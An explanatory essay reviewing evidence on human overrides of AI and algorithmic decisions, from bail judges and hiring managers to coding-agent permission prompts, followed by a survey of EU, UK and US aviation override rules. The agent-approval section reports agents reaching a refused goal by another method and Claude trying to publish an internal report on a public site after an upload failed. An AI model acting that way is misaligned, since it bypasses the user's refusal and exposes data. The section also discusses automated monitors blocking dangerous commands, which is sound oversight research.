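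The less skilled judges made mistakes like the first clerk's. They gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained more low-risk defendants who had nothing to do with it. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in criminal courts, reports that in another set of bail cases, a model trained only to imitate judges' decisions did better than the judges at reducing crime, apparently because it left out their inconsistencies.

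Public pressure did not improve judges' overrides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their earlier behavior.

### Managers who override a hiring test

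*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) found a similar pattern at 15 firms hiring for simple service jobs, such as data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. The firms' main concern was turnover, since the median worker left after 99 days, including several weeks of paid training. After the firms introduced the test, new workers stayed about 25% longer.

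An exception occurred whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed in the job for about 6% less time, even compared with managers at the same location who had similar applicants.

The data did not include job offers, so managers who seemed to make more exceptions may just have had worse luck, hiring some yellow applicants only after every green one had turned the job down. This explanation is less likely because the result held up in months with at least as many green applicants as jobs. Managers also passed over some applicants and then hired them in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed 14% longer than the reds chosen ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed 12% longer than the reds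 chosen ahead of them. Passed-over greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows chosen ahead of them, a difference that could be chance.

This still doesn't prove that banning exceptions would help. Hoffman and colleagues warn that a ban could demoralise managers and would also prevent exceptions by managers who have information the test doesn't capture.

### A trial in which the algorithm did worse

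The only randomised trial in a real court was less favourable to automation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge could release people without payment or require cash bail. In a randomly selected half of cases, the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a points system based on age and criminal history.

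Seeing the system's recommendation did not significantly change the judge's error rate. A large change was unlikely, because seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with the system only from 70% to 76%. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but that figure is from the cases in which the judge did not see them.) Following the system in every case would have been worse than leaving the decisions to the judge. It would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have behaved well without it, and its total error rate for violent crime was significantly higher than the judge's.

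This is good evidence against automating those recommendations as they stood, but weaker evidence that the judge was better at telling who was dangerous. The system recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. Only 5% of cases led to a new violent crime, so almost any rule that recommends cash bail more often will make more errors by this measure. Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing judges and algorithm at the same release rate. The two studies may therefore disagree less than they seem to, and neither rules out that a well-chosen threshold would have made the Wisconsin system more useful.

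### Some people override well

Even when overrides make decisions worse on average, some people may be good enough that they should keep their discretion. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm, with a margin of error from zero to about 20%. The differences between judges were not just luck, since each judge's performance in the earlier half of their cases predicted their performance in the later half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for noise.

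The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and the defendants they did this for looked similar on the algorithm's own measures. They seem to have made better use of information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and money troubles, while the less skilled judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

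The reply is right about the facts, but so far it gives institutions little help in choosing who should have the power to override. Neither years of experience nor a law degree predicted a judge's skill. The only background that did was police work, and judges who had it tended to perform worse. The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify reliably who should keep that power. In the fact-checking experiment, some participants were predictably better than others, but Agarwal and colleagues calculated that tailoring the division of cases to each person would hardly raise accuracy.

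### Conditions change

An algorithm that outperforms people today may fail when conditions change, but none of these studies of discretion tested that. The city in the bail study had updated its algorithm several times to match recent defendants, and the fact-checking study included no unfamiliar kinds of statements. The best evidence that people can help when an algorithm fails comes from the child-welfare screeners who corrected many wrong scores during a software fault.

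Even when conditions change, some overrides still make decisions worse. In the earlier example of a new invoice layout, 160 of the 800 answers marked 95% were wrong. The clerk who overrides amounts that look low would correct 48 errors but spoil 64 right answers, a net loss of 16. The clerk who compares the printed total would correct all 160 errors and spoil about 13 right answers.

### Accuracy is not the only aim

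Someone who overrides an accurate prediction may be pursuing another legitimate aim. Angelova and colleagues tested several such aims for the bail judges. The results were similar when they counted only violent crime. When they weighted each offence by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. More accurate judges also tended to treat white and non-white defendants with the same risk more equally, so the pursuit of fairness does not explain most of the loss in accuracy. In hiring, workers hired as exceptions were not noticeably more productive.

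The argument that overrides serve other aims is stronger in sentencing, where judges may lawfully consider punishment and deterrence as well as risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of Virginia, which introduced risk scores to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Judges often departed from the recommendations, and strict compliance would probably have meant fewer people in prison and slightly more reoffending. Whether that would be better is a value judgment that an accuracy score can't settle. But the departures were also associated with longer sentences for Black defendants, so an appeal to other aims can hide bias. An institution can distinguish legitimate aims from bias only if people must state their aims when they override and someone checks the results.

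### Having an override and deciding every case

The participants in the fact-checking experiment had to give a verdict on every statement, and bail judges have to decide every case. Their results are strong evidence against making a person decide everything, but weaker evidence about a system that acts by default and lets a person step in when there is good reason to.

The experiment suggests that routinely overriding the AI's confident answers would gain very little. Agarwal and colleagues built a statistical rule that combined the AI's assessment with each person's own judgement as well as possible. The rule was 75.3% accurate, compared with 74.9% for selective automation, in which nobody could override the confident answers. But an average can't rule out rare cases in which someone has decisive evidence. If people could prove the AI wrong in one statement out of 500, correcting those errors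 would raise accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, too little for the experiment to detect.

A firm could therefore let the invoice system pay amounts with 95% confidence without the clerk's approval, and still let the clerk change an amount when the printed total contradicts it. The fact-checking results support paying without approval. No study here tested allowing such changes, and by the arithmetic they would help only if clerks act on evidence as strong as a printed total and leave alone amounts that merely look low.

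## What gets an override used when it matters?

A useful measure helps people correct more of the AI's wrong outputs without making them reject many more right ones. Paying clerks for each override could make them override the AI more often, but they would then also reject more right answers. Some measures help people notice errors, while others make them more willing to act on them or give them more time to do so.

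### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick judgement and makes a person think, such as a checklist or a "time-out" before a doctor settles on a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of these for AI advice. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

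With the ordinary designs, people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. One version also showed the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure, but this made no significant difference. With the forcing designs, people had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. The table shows how people did when the AI picked the wrong ingredient.

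| Choice when the AI was wrong | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| The AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Another wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing wrong advice. Across all the meals, however, people picked the right ingredient about equally often with forcing (57%) and without it (56%). The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so better answers on those should have raised overall accuracy by nearly five points. People must therefore have done slightly worse when the AI was right, at about 67% instead of 72%. If those effects stayed the same, forcing would lower accuracy with an AI that was right more than about 80% of the time. This estimate is rough, but it supports saving forcing for cases where errors are common or serious.

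People also tended to do worst on the AI's errors with the designs they liked and trusted most, so a firm that chooses a design by user satisfaction may choose badly. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing helped people more if they enjoy effortful thinking. That was true for the whole task, but both groups improved about equally at finding the right ingredient.

Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of the AI's recommendations. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Some participants first had to identify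 the assumptions behind the plan, and others had to say what would happen if one step changed.

People who looked for assumptions overlooked fewer errors than people who answered the what-if question, although participants found the what-if question more helpful. Neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions, so the experiment doesn't show that either question is worth asking.

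### Teaching people about automation bias

Training is meant to change how people approach every decision. Skitka tested it in the second flight experiment, in which 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. In each pair, one student steered and pressed all the buttons. The other helped watch the gauges and map while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Over four flights, the automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

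Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid. The crews also received one of three kinds of training. Some learned that they could check the aid against the gauges and map, and others that they had to check it. The third group learned that they had to check it and also learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
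|---|---|
| Told they could check | 3.84 |
| Told they must check | 3.31 |
| Told they must check, and taught about automation bias | 2.59 |

The lesson cut commission errors by about a third compared with the usual training. The "Verify" prompt, the order to check and the second crew member had no significant effect, and none of the interventions reduced omission errors.

Some of these null results are weak. Each kind of training had only 32 crews, so the experiment may have missed a modest effect of the order to check. Skitka reports that the lesson also worked significantly better than the order alone, but because scores varied widely within each group, this difference is less certain than the one between the lesson and the usual training. The co-pilots were busy with arithmetic and could not press the buttons, so a second person with time and authority might do more.

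The lesson may have failed against omission errors because it gave students a reason to doubt the aid's instructions, and when the aid missed a problem, it gave no instruction. To catch what the aid missed, students had to keep checking the gauges while they steered, and knowing about the problem did not give them more attention for doing so. The students flew soon after their training, so the experiment can't show how long the benefit lasts.

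### Stepping in when trust is high

People get tired of a pause before every decision, but a system could pause only when they trust the AI too much. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this in *Adjust for Trust* with laypeople who answered science questions and doctors who diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Each participant made 30 decisions, each first alone and then with a simulated AI's answer and confidence. After each decision, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

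The doctors' trust in the AI affected how they used it, even though its confidence was calibrated. When they disagreed with the AI at first, doctors with high trust accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when trust was higher.

When a participant's trust rose above 8, one version of the system added reasons why the AI might be wrong. This cut over-reliance at those moments by 10% to 23%, depending on the task and the AI. In the science task, making people wait ten seconds after seeing the advice also helped. When trust fell below 5, reasons in favour of the AI's answer reduced under-reliance, but a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not. Always giving reasons against the AI's answer worked less well than giving them only when trust was high, perhaps because people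 stopped reading them.

Srinivasan and Thomason then repeated the test with a real language model, the small Llama 3.1 8B from 2024. Adapting its explanations to users' level of trust cut over-reliance from 56% to 42% when trust was high, and under-reliance from 65% to 44% when trust was low.

These comparisons are less reliable than they look. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, but they compared the groups only at moments of high or low trust, and the system's behaviour could affect who reached those moments. Each group also had only 20 doctors or 30 laypeople.

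Trust would be harder to measure in a working system, because few users would rate it after every decision. The researchers tried to estimate it from the AI's record and the user's choices, but the best estimates had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the trust people reported. High trust is also often justified, so a clerk who rates their trust in a very accurate system at 9 out of 10 may not need a warning.

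### Feedback and planted errors

In the dot experiment by Li and Steyvers, people learned to reject wrong answers because they found out after each trial whether the AI had been right. Clerks seldom find out, but a firm can give them some of this feedback by planting invoices with wrong amounts. It records whether the clerk catches each one, tells the clerk afterwards and cancels the payment.

To test how carefully people review Claude Code's permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

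The testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work. But this does not easily explain why the rate fell as the requests accumulated. The decline looks more like the loss of attention that Parasuraman and colleagues found when an automated system's reliability stayed constant.

A firm needs many planted errors to judge one person. A clerk who catches 8 out of 20 has an estimated catch rate of 40%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. With 100 planted errors, the range would narrow to roughly 30% to 50%. The planted errors must also resemble the AI's real ones. In Beck and colleagues' emissions task, people caught swapped digits far more often than broken rules, so a firm that planted only swapped digits would greatly overestimate its clerks' vigilance.

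The AI's past mistakes are a good source of realistic examples, and clerks could practise on them before they start. Practice without failures would probably do little, since people can come to believe from it that the system is always right. Planted errors might also keep clerks alert between real ones, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Being willing to disagree

Someone who notices an error may still let it pass. One remedy is to hold people accountable for the result. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with 181 participants in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors than those who were not.

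The result conflicts with the earlier experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect. Professional pilots may already feel responsible, whatever an experimenter tells them, which would leave less room for improvement. What people are held accountable for probably matters in both cases. For example, a clerk judged only on the number of invoices processed has a good reason to click "accept".

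A system's design can also weaken a person's sense of responsibility. Cummings argues in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that computer systems could erode accountability if they diminish users' sense of moral agency. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it fits Skitka's finding that students who thought the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors.

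People also need to know that they may disagree without being punished for it. Suppose the clerk's manager blames the clerk three times as much for a mistaken override as for accepting a wrong amount from the system. If p is the chance that the amount is wrong, a clerk who wants to avoid blame will override only if

p > 3 × (1 − p)

which means being more than 75% sure. If both mistakes cost the firm the same, the clerk should override at anything above 50%. The clerk may notice every error and still let many of them through. Kahn and colleagues count organisations, along with users and technical design, among the sources of automation bias, and blame of this kind is one way an organisation could cause it.

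Paperwork also discourages overrides. Suppose an amount has an even chance of being wrong, the clerk knows the right one, and an uncorrected error costs £100. An override then saves an average of £50, so a form that takes £15 worth of time is worth filling in. But if the clerk bears only a fifth of the loss, the override saves them an average of £10, and they have no reason to spend £15 worth of time on the form. The firm could shorten the form, perhaps to just the printed total, or set aside paid time for it.

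### Acting in time

Half of the drivers in de Waard's simulator experiment never took over from the failing automation, and others took over too late. A person in that position needs a control they can find without searching, a clear sign of what it has done, and the skill to continue by hand.

Bainbridge's remedy for lost skill was regular practice. The clerk could read a random sample of invoices each week without seeing the AI's answer. The firm would also learn how accurate the clerk is alone, which it needs to judge whether overrides are likely to help.

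If the firm delays payments, the clerk does not need to react quickly. Delays are less practical with AI agents because an agent can take hundreds of actions in a session, and waiting before each one would make it useless.

### Approving what an agent does

Developers of coding agents first relied on asking users for permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Many users also create rules that let some commands run without a request, so they can still refuse those commands but are no longer prompted to decide. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created such rules, most of which in effect allowed any code to run. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of internal users of its coding agent, Codex, allowed every command that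 began with "python".

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these the agent had automatic approval, in 31 the request did not give the user enough information, and some involved both. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. A user could judge the request much better if it listed the files the agent would change or delete.

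One way to get people to consider each request carefully is to ask less often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only about 0.8% of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible. If an agent asked only about those, a user would see about 8 requests for every 1,000 actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a fuller version that sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much harm they could do. The system blocks the most dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and asks a person about the rest. Its safety depends on how well it sorts them, because a person is never asked about a harmful action that is misclassified as low-risk.

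*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, recommends that requests also show whether the user could recover from the action. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets people edit the details of an action before they approve it, and the coding agent Devin asks for approval of a whole plan. A plan gives people one decision to think about instead of hundreds, but participants in Ghosh and colleagues' study often missed errors in plans too.

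Even after a user refuses a request, the agent may still do what the user wanted to prevent. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes a practitioner who refused several requests, only for the agent to continue using a different method. The practitioner could not tell whether it was still staying within the limit. Anthropic describes a case at the company in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Refusing a single command would not prevent that, so the user needs a way to forbid the outcome, such as sending the report outside the company, or to stop the whole task.

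Another option is to let an automated check review the agent's actions. Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the planted dangerous commands. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed. The published comparison does not include the rate at which safe commands were blocked, which a fair comparison also needs. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety monitoring had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check involved serious harm that the user had not asked for. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

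Even so, the evidence is strong enough to reject asking people to approve every action as a safeguard. With an automated check in place, people can still override the agent by stopping it or undoing its work. Anthropic itself recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### What does a low override rate mean?

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 requests are dangerous. Two users could then both approve 97% for very different reasons:

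| User | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused | All requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 97% |
| Careless | 1 of 10 | 29 of 990 | 97% |

A perfect reviewer would approve 99%, more than either of them, so a high approval rate does not prove over-reliance, and a fall in the rate does not prove that people have become more careful. The planted command is much better evidence, because everyone who approved it should have refused it.

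Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than new ones. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active supervision, but The Decoder stresses that the increase is small. Confirming either reading would require knowing how many interruptions prevented a mistake and how many mistakes nobody interrupted.

The informative measures are the shares of wrong and right outputs that people override. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) measured them separately by counting how many overreaching actions people blocked and how many necessary actions the agent still completed. People who reviewed the agent's actions one by one approved 96 of 238 overreaching actions (40%). In the first randomised sample of 94 people, those who wrote their own permission rules in advance blocked overreaching actions 25 percentage points less often than those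 who reviewed each action. Necessary actions went through at a high rate in both groups, so the rules made people less safe with little benefit.

A firm can audit its own decisions to estimate what share of the AI's wrong amounts, and what share of its right ones, a clerk overrides. Suppose the clerk overrides 40 of 1,000 amounts, and an audit of all 40 finds that the AI was wrong in 25 cases and right in 15. The firm must also audit the amounts the clerk accepted, to estimate how many errors the clerk missed. If it checks a random fifth of those, or 192, and finds 15 errors, there are probably about 75 among all 960. The clerk has then overridden about 25% of the wrong amounts and 1.7% of the right ones.

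The audit should also record whether each override led to the right answer. In the meal experiment, people who rejected the AI's wrong ingredient chose another wrong one about half the time with the forcing designs, and more often with the ordinary designs. If the clerk entered the right amount in only 20 of the 25 justified overrides, and replaced 15 right amounts with wrong ones, the overrides reduced the number of errors by only 5.

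To count how many of the 75 accepted errors were over-reliance in the fuller sense, the auditor has to check what the clerk could have seen. Suppose that 9 of the 15 errors in the sample contradicted a clearly printed total, and the other 6 came from totals too smudged to read. The clerk could have caught the 9 in a few seconds, so about 45 of the 75 were probably over-reliance. Clearer copies of the invoices would do more to prevent the other 30 than more careful checking by the clerk.

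## What do laws and safety rules require of a human override?

Most laws require that a person be able to override the system, and some also require that the person have training or take a real part in the decision. Few require a firm to audit its clerks' overrides, which can show whether the overrides reduce errors.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Some are part of products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Others are stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A stand-alone system in one of these fields can avoid being classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or rights. Article 14 would normally cover a system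 that ranks job applicants, but almost certainly not the clerk's invoice reader.

The main duty falls on the provider, the company that supplies the system. It must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override and stop it. Article 14 does not require a confidence display, although one could help overseers interpret the output.

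The text published by the European Commission requires that overseers be "enabled" to do these things, "as appropriate and proportionate". On a narrow reading, a provider complies by warning overseers about automation bias and giving them a working override, even if they never catch an error. A stricter reading would rest on the requirement that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", so a provider might be in breach if its overseers missed most errors in testing. No court has settled the question, because the article does not apply yet.

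For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, the article also bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. It does not specify whether the second person may see the first one's verdict, although checks catch fewer errors when they are not independent. The EU or a member state can waive the requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work if it considers two checks disproportionate.

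Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), postponed its application. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also lists the new dates.

| High-risk system | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone system | From 2 December 2027 |
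| System in a regulated product | From 2 August 2028 |
| System already on the market before the relevant date | Only if its design changes significantly afterwards |
| System intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if its design has not changed |

The rule in the third row could exempt many systems for years. A provider can keep selling new copies of an old model without meeting the requirements, as long as the design stays the same.

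The Omnibus also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it. Now they must "take measures to support" that knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

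### Human intervention in data-protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as a refusal of credit. An organisation may automate such decisions only if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person affected has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person contest the decision and have a human review it.

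The Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for breaking this rule, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve (2026) in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making*. Uber had automatically suspended drivers who had low customer ratings or whom it suspected of fraud, and permanently deactivated the accounts of drivers whose ratings stayed low. The fine was almost 2% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025. Uber has appealed.

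The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed its rules on automated decisions. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, organisations may generally automate significant decisions, with tighter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, these provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive.

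In both places, much depends on when a decision counts as "solely" automated. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) quotes EU guidance that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". UK law now sets a similar test, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

In its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, says a reviewer should consider the relevant data, understand the system's limits and have the authority to change the outcome, all before the decision takes effect. This applies to every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough. In its November report *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the ICO still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

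Suppose a lender adopted the selective automation that Agarwal and colleagues tested, in which the AI decides the high-confidence cases and people decide the rest. Under the draft guidance, the high-confidence cases would be solely automated because nobody reviews them. A UK lender could do this if it provided the safeguards, while an EU lender would first need to qualify for one of the three exceptions.

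An override that nobody uses would not pass the ICO's test. It would apparently pass the much easier test for the UK's intelligence services, under which a decision is entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision".

Under the ordinary UK test, the safeguards for automated decisions no longer apply if a reviewer is meaningfully involved. The person affected then loses the right to contest the decision under those safeguards, even though they may have the best evidence that it is wrong. This gives firms a reason to overstate how thorough their reviewers are. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply the requirement for meaningful involvement inconsistently. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, the ICO also found that hiring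 tools described as "decision-support" often had no meaningful human involvement.

Regulators have difficulty recognising a token reviewer. Green notes that some guidance treats very frequent agreement with the algorithm as a warning sign, but if a system is right 95% of the time, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 95% of the time. A reviewer who disagrees more often to look independent will overturn correct answers. The time spent on each case is not a reliable sign either, since people in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues spent as long on the tables they misjudged as on the ones they got right.

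### The autopilot disconnect

The US Federal Aviation Administration has an exact rule for one kind of override, disconnecting the autopilot. Section 25.1329 of its standards for large aircraft requires a quick-disconnect control on both pilots' control wheels, or the equivalent, and each pilot must be able to reach it easily while steering.

The rule also requires that disconnecting the autopilot in normal conditions cause no more than a minor disturbance to the flight path. Each pilot must then get a visible and audible warning that differs from every other warning in the cockpit. If a pilot pushes against the controls without first disconnecting the autopilot, the autopilot must not create a hazard. The manufacturer must also assess what would happen if the disconnect failed.

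A test pilot can check most of this by using the controls. Article 14, by comparison, requires a "stop" button "or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state", but leaves open where the button goes and what counts as safe. Some of this vagueness is unavoidable in a rule that covers both medical devices and software for ranking job applicants. Technical standards should supply the detail, but they are late, which was one of the EU's reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

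Even the autopilot rule ensures only that the override works when a pilot uses it. The crew of the Airbus that crashed near Strasbourg could have disconnected the autopilot, but they apparently did not realise it was in the wrong mode. The current US rule also requires the design to minimise confusion about what the automation is doing, which is much harder to test than the position of a button.

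### Do these rules assume too much?

Green argues that most laws on human oversight rely on abilities people don't have. Of the 41 policies on government algorithms in Green's survey, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion and seven require "meaningful" human input. Those seven call for overseers to disagree when necessary, understand the algorithm and weigh all the relevant information. But according to Green, people often override algorithms wrongly, explanations can make them trust wrong advice more, and automation bias persists even after training.

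Green's second criticism is that these policies make bad systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a COMPAS risk score when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score that never changes a sentence is useless. If it does change sentences, the court should have asked whether it was accurate and fair enough to use, instead of relying on judges to correct it.

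The first criticism is too sweeping. The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County corrected many wrong scores, as Green acknowledges, and Skitka's lesson on automation bias reduced commission errors without eliminating them. Oversight that is far from perfect can also be worthwhile. The clerk who corrects 29 of every 100 errors is useful if they change few right answers to wrong ones.

Defenders of the AI Act can add that it does not rely on oversight alone. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that high-risk systems must also meet other requirements, such as those on risk management, data, record keeping and accuracy. This reasonably answers the charge that the law uses overseers to excuse bad systems, at least where the other requirements are strict. But this answer does not cover systems that would be unjust even if they worked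 perfectly. Green puts police facial recognition in this group and thinks better oversight would only make such systems harder to oppose.

### Who takes the blame?

The person who can override a system is easy to blame for its errors. Green describes a case in Detroit, where police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a facial-recognition system produced an incorrect match. The three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline.

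Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible, because they chose to put the system into use. That seems right, but the officers still bear some responsibility. At that error rate, a match has about a 4% chance of being correct, so officers who knew that figure and still arrested someone because of a match would clearly be over-relying on the system. Blaming an overseer who had no way to see the error is much harder to justify.

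The newer laws give overseers some protection because they place the legal duties on organisations. The Dutch authority fined Uber, not the employees who ran its suspension process, and Article 14 applies to the companies that design high-risk systems. But neither law stops an employer from disciplining an overseer for missing an error that most people would have missed.

### Showing that oversight works

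Green would keep human oversight but require a government agency to show that it works before relying on it. The agency would publish a report on whether the decision is suitable for an algorithm, how well the algorithm performs, and what evidence there is that staff can oversee it. Experiments would start with members of the public and then move on to the professionals who would use the system. The agency would keep monitoring overrides after introducing the system.

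The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. One of Green's models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

While the evidence is missing, Green's usual default is to leave the decision to people, but they may do worse than the algorithm would, as most of the bail judges apparently did. Laboratory results can also mislead if the test contains far more errors than real work does. Still, it is reasonable to put the burden of proof on the agency, since it holds the records and can run the tests, unlike the people affected by its decisions.

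Current rules mostly ask for evidence that is easier to produce:

| Requirement | What an inspector can check | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers can override the output (AI Act) | The control exists and works | How many wrong outputs they override |
| Overseers can stay aware of automation bias (AI Act) | Training materials and attendance | Whether they check more carefully |
| Meaningful human involvement (UK data protection) | The reviewer's authority, training and records | Whether reviews correct wrong decisions |
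| Pilots can disconnect the autopilot (US aviation) | The control's position and what it does | Whether pilots notice that they need it |

A rule could instead set a standard for results, such as requiring overseers to catch at least half of the wrong outputs, and an inspector could test this with planted errors. The rule would also need to limit how many correct outputs the overseers make wrong, because when a system is accurate, overriding even a small share of its correct outputs can introduce more errors than the overseers fix.

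None of the rules described here sets such limits. The AI Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after selling them, and the Commission must publish guidance on this monitoring by September 2027, which could recommend tests of this kind. Planted errors are especially useful where real ones are hard to detect. An employer seldom learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job, so it can't count how many good applicants its reviewers let the system reject. But it can include some applications that experts have already assessed and check how the reviewers handle them.
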